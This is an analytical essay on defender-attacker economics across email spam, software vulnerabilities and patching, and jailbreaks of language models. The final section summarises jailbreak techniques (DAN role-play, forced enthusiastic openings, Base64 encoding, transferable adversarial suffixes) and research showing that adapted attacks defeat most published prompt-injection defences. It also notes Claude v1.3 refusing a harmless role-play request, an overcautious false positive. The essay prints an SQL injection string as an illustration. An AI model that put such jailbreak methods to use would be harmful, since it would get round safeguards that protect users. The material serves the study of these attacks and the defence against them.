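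Authentication shows which domain a message came from but not whether the domain's owner is honest. When Microsoft released a related scheme called SenderID in 2004, more spammers than legitimate senders used it at first. The spammers registered new domains and truthfully declared them as the source of their spam. The standards still help filters, because a domain can earn a good reputation only if others can't forge its name.

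Companies and police also attacked the botnets directly. In November 2008 internet providers disconnected McColo, a hosting company in California whose servers controlled several large botnets. Spam worldwide fell by more than half almost overnight, then recovered over the following months as the operators found new hosts. In March 2011 Microsoft and US marshals seized the servers that controlled Rustock, a botnet of about a million computers, and it never recovered.

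The theory that better filters lead to more spam fitted the facts in 2006 but not in later years. Kaspersky classified about 47% of email as spam in 2024, far below the peak of 80% or more. Filters kept improving over that period, but spammers also lost their largest botnets and some of their ways of collecting money.

### What a million messages earn

To measure the income from spam, Kanich and colleagues infected some of their own machines in 2008 with the malware behind Storm, a large botnet. Storm used these machines to pass orders from its operators to the infected computers that sent the spam. The researchers changed the links in some of these orders so that the spam led to their own copy of an online pharmacy, which took no payments and collected no personal details. They counted how many people visited and how many tried to buy something.

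Over 26 days, Storm's computers tried to send almost 350 million of the altered pharmacy messages. Mail servers accepted about a quarter of them. Roughly 10,500 people visited the site and 28 tried to buy, about one for every 12 million messages. *The Economics of Spam* (Schneier, 2008) reports that their orders would have totaled $2,731.88. The researchers estimated that they had observed 1.5% of the botnet, so the whole pharmacy campaign may have brought in about $7,000 a day.

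That is about $8 per million messages. Spammers who advertised for a pharmacy usually received a commission of 40% to 50%, which would have left them $3 or $4. Kanich and colleagues put the retail price of sending a million messages at just under $80, and *The economics of spam*, lecture notes from MIT, puts it at $60. Someone who hired a botnet at those prices for this campaign would have lost most of what they spent. The campaign could be profitable only for people who sent the messages much more cheaply, for instance through their own botnet.

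The researchers warned against applying their conversion rate to other campaigns, and they could not measure repeat orders, which would raise the income. But the figures show how a small charge per message can make bulk spam unprofitable. A hundredth of a cent per message would cost a spammer $100 per million messages, many times what this campaign earned per million. Several people proposed such charges, but a charge works only if most mail systems adopt it, and few had a reason to go first.

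Reiley and Rao estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year and brought spammers and the merchants they advertised about $200 million worldwide, a ratio of about 100 to 1. They estimated that the ratio for car theft is about a third as high. The costs of spam include the time people spend deleting it, the important messages they lose in the junk folder, and mail servers. Hern (2012), in *The economics of spam*, quotes their estimate that providers need more than five times as much server capacity with spam than they would without it.

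In *Is SPAM a public policy problem?*, published on Digitopoly, the economist Joshua Gans questions the arithmetic behind the estimate. About $14 billion of it is users' time, assuming that each message takes five seconds to deal with and that an hour is worth $25. Gans thinks one second is more realistic, which would reduce this part to $2.8 billion. Adding $6.5 billion for technology would give a total of $9.3 billion and a ratio of about 47 to 1. Gans also sees the cost as a consequence of letting strangers write to one another. People could avoid it by accepting messages only from those they know, but then strangers couldn't reach them.

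Technology makes up about a third of Reiley and Rao's estimate, and that expense continues even when the filters work. They wanted to supplement the filters by making it harder for spammers to earn money. *All the Spammers in the World May Only Make $200 Million a Year* quotes their proposal to intervene at "choke points" such as payment processing, to make many campaigns unprofitable even at $20 to $50 per million messages.

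In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Kirill Levchenko and colleagues followed the links in spam to the shops behind them and bought medicines, software and imitation luxury goods to see which banks took the money. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. The banks were a choke point because spammers can replace a blocked web address within minutes for a few dollars, but replacing a bank takes much longer. Few banks will accept such customers, and each new account requires an application.

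Makers of the genuine products began ordering from these shops and complaining to Visa and Mastercard, which pressured the banks. A 2012 study by several of the same researchers found that this disrupted the shops' business, and some closed. The method worked because customers paid by card and the payment networks had rules against such sales. It is less useful against criminals who ask for gift cards or cryptocurrency, or who steal passwords.

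### Whether the filters have won

Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and stops nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. On these figures, up to about 15 million get through each day. That is tolerable when the messages are advertisements, but it would not be if they were language model responses that helped with biological weapons. According to Ferrara, Cisco advertises a similar detection rate for one of its products, with fewer than one false positive in a million.

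Both companies sell the service they are rating, and outsiders can't check the figures. The percentages also depend on what each company counts. In 2023 Google said that a new text-processing method, designed to handle misspellings and lookalike characters, had improved Gmail's spam detection rate by 38%. A filter that already blocks 99.9% of spam can't block 38% more of it, so the two numbers must measure different things. Still, most people who use a large provider see little bulk spam. *Email Spam Filtering* (Cormack, 2006) already described filters as "remarkably effective" and better than one would expect from the machine-learning methods of the time.

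The large providers can now set rules for everyone who sends mail in bulk. Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts to authenticate their mail with SPF, DKIM and DMARC. These senders must also let recipients unsubscribe from marketing with one click and keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.3%. Yahoo introduced similar rules at the same time, and Microsoft followed in 2025. Google says that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024. That figure doesn't measure the drop in spam, since spammers can authenticate their own domains, but the rules give them fewer ways to disguise where their mail comes from.

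Bulk spam is therefore a good example of a stable advantage for defenders. Spammers have adapted for more than 25 years, and each adaptation has made spam more complicated to send without bringing large volumes of it back to people's inboxes.

Cormack's definition of spam excludes a message meant for one individual, even if it contains a fraud or a virus, so a filter can be excellent at stopping spam and still miss fraud aimed at particular people. Phishing, in which criminals pose as someone the victim trusts to obtain passwords or money, works better when it is personal. Ferrara describes a 2006 experiment at Indiana University in which 16% of recipients gave their login details after a message from a stranger, and 72% after one that seemed to come from a friend.

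In business email fraud, the criminal poses as a manager or supplier and asks an employee to pay an invoice into a new account. The message may contain no link or attachment, and only one person receives it, so filters have no earlier reports to learn from. If the criminal has broken into the supplier's real mailbox, the message also passes every authentication check. The FBI received 21,442 complaints about this kind of fraud in 2024, with losses of $2.77 billion. The average loss was about $129,000 per complaint, while the Storm spam campaign earned about $8 per million messages, so a criminal committing this fraud can profitably spend days on one victim.

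Language models can reduce that work to minutes. In 2005 Lowd and Meek foresaw spammers using a language model for the more modest task of turning a list of innocent words into plausible sentences. Twenty years later, researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda estimated how much malicious email was written by AI. To train a detector, they assumed that people had written everything sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. By April 2025 the detector classified 51% of spam and 14% of business email fraud as AI-written.

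The sample contained only messages that Barracuda had caught, so it can't show whether AI-written messages evade filters more often. The AI-written messages were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than the others, but were no more urgent. Spammers seemed to use AI mainly to improve their English and to produce variations of the same message, which earlier software already did, though more crudely.

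Experiments with personalized phishing messages suggest a larger effect. Fredrik Heiding and colleagues (2024) had a language model search the internet for information about volunteers and write each of them a phishing message. Of the recipients, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for messages written by human experts and far above the 12% for ordinary phishing. The study had only 101 participants. In 2025 Heiding and Reuters sent phishing messages written by popular chatbots to 108 elderly volunteers, and about 11% clicked.

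The two experiments measured clicks, not stolen money, and did not test whether the messages would have passed a provider's filters. If criminals send a different message to every victim, defences that compare messages with known spam become less useful. But they still need to send from an address with a good reputation, which AI-written text doesn't provide.

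## Software vulnerabilities and patches since 2003

Mail providers can't stop strangers from writing, so they have to judge every message. Software makers are in a better position because their attackers depend on a mistake in the maker's own program, which the maker can correct. Security people call the mistake a vulnerability or flaw, a working method of abusing it an exploit, and the correction a patch. But a patch protects only the computers that have it installed, and it shows attackers where the mistake was.

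### The life of one flaw

The WannaCry outbreak of 2017 began with an error that a Microsoft programmer had made many years earlier. Part of Windows' file-sharing code miscalculated the size of a list, so it could write more data into memory than it had reserved space for. An attacker could send a malformed message over the network that made the extra data run as a program. Ordinary computers never send such messages, so the error caused no visible trouble.

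The US National Security Agency (NSA) found the flaw and wrote an exploit for it, later known as EternalBlue. Former officials told the *Washington Post* that the agency used the exploit for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. During that time the flaw was a zero-day, meaning attackers were exploiting it before a patch existed.

In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, an exploit stolen from the NSA. Microsoft had released a patch for the vulnerability a month earlier, on 14 March. On 12 May, 59 days after the patch became available, someone released WannaCry, a ransomware program that used EternalBlue to spread from one computer to the next. Within days it had infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals had to turn patients away.

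The NSA's specialists had done the work of finding the flaw. After the exploit was published, each use took almost no effort, and WannaCry's developers needed much less skill than the specialists had.

Researchers find many flaws and first report them only to the software's maker. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the usual convention, under which the researcher publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after the patch if the maker releases one early. The deadline stops the maker from ignoring the report, and the delay gives users time to install the patch.

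### Monthly patches and what they give away

The worst outbreaks of 2003 also exploited flaws Microsoft had already fixed. The Slammer worm struck in January, six months after the patch, and the Blaster worm in August, 26 days after. Administrators had trouble keeping up, partly because patches arrived on unpredictable days and each one could break something their companies depended on. In October 2003 Microsoft began releasing its patches together on the second Tuesday of each month. This let companies plan their testing, and several other software makers adopted their own schedules.

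Attackers could also plan around patches, because they could use a patch to find the flaw it fixed. Suppose a program reads a length n from an incoming file, adds 2, stores the sum in 16 bits, and reserves that many bytes. Sixteen bits can hold numbers only up to 65,535, so if n is 65,534, the sum of 65,536 wraps round to 0. The program then reserves no memory but still writes 65,534 bytes. The patch adds one line that rejects any n above 65,533. Someone who compares the old program with the new one can tell at once from that line which value to send to computers without the patch.

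In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues described software that generates exploits from patches. It compared the unpatched and patched versions of a program, found the checks that only the patched version made, and calculated inputs that would fail them. It produced exploits for five Microsoft programs from Windows Update patches, in some cases within minutes. They concluded that delivering patches gradually is dangerous, because the first person to receive one can attack those who are still waiting. One remedy they discussed was to send everyone an encrypted patch in advance, then release the short key to all at once.

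Errata Security argued in *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) that the paper was overstated. Its "exploits" triggered the flaw but mostly didn't give the attacker control of the machine, and the method automated only one of many steps, and only in certain cases. Errata Security also pointed out that hackers had been studying patches by hand for years, which makes the result less novel but supports the warning behind it. The problem is worse for open-source software, because a fix often appears in the public code weeks before the project announces it and users receive it.

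### Whether finding flaws makes software safer

Rescorla argued in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005) that if patches help attackers, honest researchers may do harm by looking for flaws at all. The argument can be reduced to a line of algebra that compares two choices for a researcher who has just found a flaw. Let C_pub be the harm attackers do between the announcement of the flaw and when most users have the patch. Let C_priv be the harm they do while only they know of the flaw, and let p be the chance that an attacker would have found the same flaw later.

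If the researcher reports the flaw, the harm is C_pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, an attacker finds it with probability p, uses it in secret, and is eventually noticed, so the expected harm is p × (C_priv + C_pub). Reporting is better only if

p > C_pub / (C_priv + C_pub).

If the two harms are equal, p must exceed one half. Rescorla expected private use to do less harm than public exploitation because fewer attackers know about the flaw, and that difference raises the threshold above one half.

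The chance that a flaw will be rediscovered depends on how many flaws the program has. If it has 10,000 and attackers find ten a year at random, a given flaw has a one in 1,000 chance of being found that year. Steady fixing would help if it depleted the flaws, in which case researchers would find fewer each year. Rescorla looked for such a decline in reports about widely used operating systems. He could not rule out that the rate of discovery for any one program stayed constant over long periods.

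A year later, Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* did find a decline. They studied fifteen versions of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for their attention to security, over 7.5 years and traced each of 140 reported flaws to the version that introduced it. About 62% of the flaws predated the first version in the study, as did 61% of the lines of code in the last. Researchers reported these old flaws less and less often, which is strong statistical evidence that the supply in unchanged code was shrinking. It shrank slowly, and the first half of the old flaws reported during the study took more than two and a half years to find. Ozment had estimated a faster decline from less data in an earlier paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*. He later added a note to it telling readers to use the slower figures.

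Fewer reports could also mean that fewer people were looking. But *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years, added nine years of the Firefox browser, and found that both became more secure. It also found that today's developers do not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors. Fixing reduces the flaws in old code, but programmers add new ones with every release. That may explain why *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) found no sign of diminishing returns in 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, the project behind Firefox, or in smaller samples for two Apache programs. Rescorla's pessimism therefore seems reasonable for a product that keeps growing, but too strong for code that nobody changes.

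His other quantity, the chance of rediscovery, was mostly guesswork until 2017, when the RAND Corporation obtained data from people who find flaws and keep them secret. Ablon and Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* studied just over 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, they came from a private research group whose members are active in the markets for exploits. Flaws stayed secret and usable for an average of 6.9 years after the group found them. The Intercept (2017) reports that a quarter of the exploits lasted less than 18 months and another quarter lasted a decade or longer. Neither the severity of a flaw nor the popularity of the program predicted how long it would last.

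According to CyberScoop, others had found and made public 0.87% of the group's flaws after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. With a 40% chance of rediscovery (p = 0.4), reporting a flaw reduces harm in Rescorla's comparison only if private use would do at least 1.5 times as much damage as public exploitation.

The true chance of rediscovery is probably higher, because Ablon and Bogart could count only rediscoveries that became public and so missed any flaw that a second group had found and kept secret. Their sample may also contain flaws that are harder to find than usual. In 2017, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied flaws that researchers had reported in browsers and Android phones, and estimated that someone else finds 15% to 20% of them within a year. Lawfare notes that if rediscovery is rare enough, a government agency weighing the risks in good faith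 would seldom disclose a flaw it uses. But that calculation omits the risk of theft, and the thieves who took EternalBlue didn't need to rediscover the flaw it exploited.

### From the patch to the attack

Google's Mandiant measures how quickly attackers use flaws. Its "time to exploit" is the average number of days from the release of a patch to the first known exploitation, and it is negative if attackers came first. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google's Mandiant* gives the values up to 2023, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the later ones:

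| Period | Average time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

Patches can still protect users when the average is −7 days. Suppose attackers exploit seven flaws 20 days before the patch and three others 30 days after it. The average is (−140 + 90)/10 = −5 days, yet a company that installs every patch within a week avoids the attacks on the last three. The average also falls when the share of zero-days rises, even if attackers work no faster. Of 138 exploited flaws from 2023 that Mandiant examined, 97 were zero-days, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. Attackers were most likely to start using the other 41 within a month of the patch.

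The number of zero-days that attackers are known to use each year has not risen sharply. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. These counts include only the zero-days that someone noticed being used. Researchers and companies publicly catalogue more than 40,000 flaws a year. Criminals seeking money used nine of the 90. Companies that sell surveillance tools to governments accounted for more than traditional state espionage groups did, for the first time in Google's records.

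Many victims could have been protected by a patch that was already available to them. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Eclypsium quotes Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the catalogued flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Qualys, the security company that supplied the data, analysed more than a billion repair records. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, compares the work to a treadmill that is speeding up. In Verizon's data, exploited flaws also overtook stolen passwords as the most common way into a victim's network. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers blame the patching workload more than attackers' use of AI.

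The typical organisation had about 50% more critical flaws to fix than a year earlier, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*. Each patch may need testing, and some require a hospital or factory to stop a machine. Browsers and phones do better because they mostly update themselves. A company that runs its software on its own servers, such as the provider of a hosted language model, can change it for all users at once.

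### How CVSS rates severity

Organisations that can't install every patch immediately need to know which ones matter most. Many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. Version 3.1, which is still widely used, starts with eight questions. Four concern how easy the flaw is to exploit: from where the attacker can reach it (AV), how complex the attack is (AC), what privileges the attacker needs (PR), and whether a user has to do something, such as open a file (UI). Three concern the damage to the confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) of the system. The last is whether the damage extends beyond the flawed component. If it does not, the formula is:

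Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Score = Exploitability + Impact, with a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

Each answer has a fixed value. For example, C, I and A are each 0.56 for a high loss, 0.22 for a low one and 0 for none. These are the scores for two flaws that both give the attacker complete control:

| | Reachable over the internet, no account needed | Needs an ordinary account on the machine |
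|---|---|---|
| AV | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| AC | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| PR | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| UI | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Exploitability | 3.89 | 1.83 |
| Impact | 5.87 | 5.87 |
| Score | 9.8 (critical) | 7.8 (high) |

In the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), scores from 7.0 count as high and scores from 9.0 as critical. Version 4.0, released in 2023, replaced the earlier formula with a table based on experts' comparisons but uses similar criteria. Draft scales for jailbreaks likewise cover both ease of use and harm.

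A CVSS base score describes how bad an attack would be, not how likely it is. Most flaws with high scores never appear in a known attack, so an organisation that patches by score alone may fix hundreds before reaching one that criminals are using. But the number of exploited flaws is growing. The security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed flaws with scores of 7 or more that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71.

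### What exploit prices show

Brokers buy exploits and sell them to governments, and some publish their prices. In 2016 the broker Zerodium offered up to $1.5 million for a method of taking over an iPhone remotely. In 2019 it offered $2 million for one that needs no action by the phone's owner, and in 2024 another broker, Crowdfense, offered $5 million to $7 million. Apple doubled its top reward to $2 million in 2025 for researchers who report such attacks.

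These offers suggest that the cost of discovery has risen, but they measure it poorly because they are advertised maximums and would also rise if there were more customers with larger budgets. Ablon and Bogart found that once the group had a flaw, it took a median of only 22 days to develop a working exploit. They concluded that labour explained little of the price, which depended more on scarcity and on the exploit's value to the buyer. One firm told them that it charged three to five times Zerodium's published prices.

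Attackers' behaviour is better evidence. Charrier and colleagues found several attacks on phones in 2025 that needed three or more flaws in sequence, because phone makers had put barriers between the parts of the system. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the year's zero-days, far below their share in 2021 and 2022, which suggests that efforts to harden them have worked, though attackers may also have become better at hiding. A record 48% of zero-days were in products for businesses, and about half of those were in security and networking equipment, where many of the flaws were basic. Some attackers seem to have moved to easier targets because phones and browsers became harder to attack, much as chip cards led thieves to move online.

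### Removing a whole class of flaws

A patch removes one mistake, and the next programmer can make the same one elsewhere. SQL injection, which the researcher Jeff Forristal described publicly in 1998, shows how a change of method can do more. Many websites store their data in a database and query it in a language called SQL. A careless programmer builds the query by pasting in whatever the visitor typed:

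`SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '[name]' AND password = '[password]'`

A visitor who types `' OR 1=1 --` as the name closes the quotation early. The database then looks for users whose name is empty or for whom 1 equals 1, which is true for every user. It treats the rest of the line, including the password check, as a comment.

The programmer could filter out suspicious input, but blocking apostrophes would turn away a visitor called O'Brien, and attackers can often encode a character so that the filter misses it. A prepared statement makes the filter unnecessary. The program first sends the query with gaps in it:

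`SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ? AND password = ?`

The database works out the structure of this command before it receives any input. It then fills the gaps with the visitor's text and treats that text only as data, so it looks up `' OR 1=1 --` as a name and finds no such user. Cleverer wording doesn't help the attacker, because nothing entered in that field can become part of the command. Nobody has found an equivalent for language models, which process instructions and data as one stream of text.

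Prepared statements have existed for decades, but SQL injection attacks still succeed. In 2023 a criminal group used SQL injection against MOVEit, a file-transfer program, and stole data from more than 2,000 organisations. Charrier and colleagues found that it was still common among the 2025 zero-days in business equipment with web interfaces. Programmers have to use prepared statements for every query, because an attacker needs only one query where they forgot. The gaps in a prepared statement also accept only values, not the names of columns or tables, so programmers have to check those names some other way. One of the flaws that Claude recently found, in the health-data system DHIS2, was an SQL injection through a column name.

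The flaw behind EternalBlue belongs to a larger class called memory errors. The languages C and C++ allow these errors because they let a program write beyond the memory it has reserved, or keep using memory it has already given up. Rust, a newer language, has a compiler that rejects most programs that could do this, and the finished program checks for the remaining cases as it runs. Google began to write new parts of Android in Rust and other memory-safe languages around 2019, when memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities. Google reported that this share had fallen to 24% in 2024 and to less than 20% in 2025. The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so growth in other flaws does not alone explain the falling share.

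Google achieved this without rewriting most of the old code. Its engineers found that five-year-old code had 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code, which agrees with what Ozment and Schechter saw in OpenBSD. Once new code stopped adding memory errors, ordinary fixing could reduce the ones that remained. Safe languages have gaps too. Rust, for example, lets programmers switch off some checks in code marked "unsafe". Across all products, memory errors still made up roughly 35% of zero-days in 2025.

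Patching one flaw at a time looks like an endless cycle, because programmers keep introducing new flaws. Defenders have something closer to a stable advantage against memory errors in Android, though this is one class of flaw in one product.

### What AI flaw-finding changed in 2026

In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The programme was meant to let defenders search for flaws before Anthropic released any model of that class to the public. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. The network company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them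 high or critical.

Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects for flaws. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of the findings that the model had rated high or critical. Of these, 90.6% were real flaws, but only 62.4% deserved that rating. One flaw, in the encryption library wolfSSL, would have let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a bank's website is genuine.

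Volunteers maintain much of this software, and they could not keep up. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes the public totals for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November. They cover flaws of every severity found by all Claude models:

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
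| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share doubled while the backlog tripled. In May, Anthropic could attribute the small number of patches partly to the 90-day deadlines, most of which had not yet passed. By November, the deadlines had passed for everything reported in May. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, about 60% of the reports would still have had no known patch.

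The totals are approximate. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the November findings to maintainers without an outside check, so some may be false alarms. It also misses some patches that maintainers release unannounced. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three totals fell between October and November because many reported findings turned out to be duplicates. Outsiders can verify only part of the record, since Anthropic withholds the details of each flaw until its deadline has passed. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, complained that the site still showed just 27 fixed flaws almost three weeks after its launch. By November the findings had received 733 official identifiers, but the site lists only those already public.

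The main constraint on patching is people's time. A high or critical flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. Some maintainers, who were already receiving large numbers of worthless reports written with AI, asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The Center for Internet Security says some programmes that paid for reports, including the one for the widely used tool cURL, closed because they could no longer handle the backlog. In a later post about expanding Project Glasswing, Anthropic said it will shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting the patches installed.

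Large organisations that had early access and their own programmers therefore benefited first. Companies using a publicly available Claude model on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November. Customers benefit only when they install the updates, and they now have more to install. One release by Palo Alto Networks, which makes security equipment, contained over five times as many patches as usual. Attackers can also use each patch to find the flaw it fixes, and AI can speed up the comparison of patched and unpatched programs that Brumley and colleagues automated in 2008.

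AI also changes both sides of Rescorla's comparison. Claude's duplicate findings suggest that repeated searches with similar models often find the same flaws. An attacker with a comparable model would then have a good chance of finding a flaw that a defender has found, so p would be well above RAND's 5.7% a year, and keeping a flaw secret would be riskier than it was in 2005. But C_pub also rises if attackers can turn a patch into an exploit within hours while organisations take 43 days to install it. About two thirds of the Claude-found flaws with published CVE records, the standard public identifiers, are memory errors, which safer languages could largely prevent in new code.

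## Jailbreaks and patched refusals, 2022 to 2024

In the first two years after ChatGPT's release, when a language model answered a request it should have refused, its developer usually trained it on more examples of what to refuse, but users kept finding wordings that the training had not covered. The developer could not trace the failure to a line of code and correct it, as a software maker can with a flaw in a program.

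Jailbreaks began to circulate almost as soon as ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022. Many were role-play prompts. The best known, DAN ("Do Anything Now"), gave ChatGPT detailed instructions for playing a character without restrictions. Others put the request inside a sentimental story, such as one about a mother who used to recite a dangerous recipe at bedtime. Writing such prompts took patience but little technical skill.

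*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from 803 accounts. About 79% of these accounts shared a jailbreak only once, but 28 refined theirs for more than 100 days. Five prompts succeeded about 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days.

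OpenAI did respond. After it released a new version of ChatGPT on 6 November 2023, about 71% of the collected prompts worked less than 10% of the time. Shen and colleagues then took the most effective prompts and changed a few of their words:

| Share of words changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| 1% | 52% |
| 5% | 78% |
| 10% | 86% |

Changing one word in ten undid most of the update's effect on these prompts, much as rewording a blocked message helped spammers. The update had blocked the prompts' wording but not the mechanism that made them work. Developers have since replaced all the models in these early tests, so the success rates don't describe current systems.

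### Why refusal training left gaps

A developer trains a model to predict the text in a very large collection, then to follow instructions, and then to refuse harmful requests. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons the last step fails.

They called the first *competing objectives*. The model has learned to be helpful, to continue text plausibly and to be safe, and an attacker can set these goals against each other. One of their attacks told the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic sentence. The instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it, and in ordinary text a refusal almost never follows such an opening. GPT-4 complied with 22% of the harmful requests. When the required opening was only "Hello!", it complied with 6%, which supports this explanation.

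The other reason was *mismatched generalization*. A model learns from far more varied text than its safety training covers, so it has abilities it hasn't been trained to use safely. GPT-4, for example, could read Base64, a code that represents data as letters and digits, and it answered 34% of the harmful requests written that way. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, mostly because it didn't understand them. Because the more capable model was more vulnerable to this attack, Wei and colleagues doubted that making models larger would solve the problem.

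"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" (2023) reports tests of 28 attacks on 32 harmful requests drawn from the developers' own safety tests. For every request, at least one attack worked on GPT-4 and at least one worked on Anthropic's Claude v1.3. On a further 317 requests, the three best attacks together succeeded on 96% with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

Anthropic had apparently patched Claude against one kind of attack by training it to refuse harmful role-play. Claude resisted every role-play attack, including one that worked on GPT-4 for 75% of the requests. But it also refused a harmless request framed as the same role-play, a false positive, and other kinds of attack still worked on it.

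Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a success, whether or not it was accurate, so their figures probably overstate how much usable help an attacker would have got. They also couldn't see how the companies had trained their models, so their evidence for the two causes was indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called their account a prominent hypothesis and said researchers did not understand well enough why safeguards fail. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new support for mismatched generalization, from attacks that a model blocks individually but not in combination.

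### Attacks that carry over from one model to another

The early jailbreakers wrote their prompts by hand. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, had a computer search for attack texts on open-weight models, then tried the results on commercial models that the search had never touched. They used 388 harmful requests and counted a success if at least one of several attack texts worked:

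| Model | Plain request | With the attack texts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 2.1% |

If attacks carry over between models, an attacker can test them privately on a downloaded model, as malware writers do with their own copy of an antivirus program, and send the provider of a hosted model only the finished attack. But attacks don't always carry over, as the results for Claude 2 show. Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models may have been easier targets because one of the open-weight models was trained on ChatGPT's answers and so resembled it.

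Automated search turned out to be less of a threat than these figures suggested. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes the existing automated attacks as slow, expensive and routinely worse than expert humans. Nasr and Carlini had also worked on the 2023 paper.

### The warning from image classifiers

Zou and colleagues feared that language models would repeat the history of image classifiers, programs that name what is in a picture. In 2013 researchers found that they could make a classifier fail by changing an image too slightly for people to notice. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini shows a picture of a cat, changed in this way, that a classifier labels as guacamole with 99% confidence.

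Attackers usually find the change by computing a gradient, which shows how altering each pixel would affect the classifier's answer, and following it step by step towards a mistake. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them only made the gradient misleading or useless, for instance by altering the image at random before classifying it, so the standard search could no longer find mistakes that were still there. Athalye and colleagues adapted the search to each of these defences and defeated six completely and one partly, within the limits that each defence's inventors had set on the attacker.

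The remaining two defences used adversarial training, in which the developer generates attacks during training and teaches the classifier to resist them. The better one still classified 47% of images correctly under attack, and its inventors' claims held up. But it offered limited protection against other kinds of change to the image and was hard to apply to large image collections. Athalye and colleagues note that a defender has to show that no attack works, when an attacker needs only one that does.

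Nasr and colleagues repeated the exercise for language models with 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but they had used fixed lists of old attacks or weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence:

| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
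| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel failed every time; 76% for MELON, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

Testing a defense against a fixed list of attacks can be very misleading. Old attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, while adapted attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selection of the tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the participants collectively solved all of the selected tasks.

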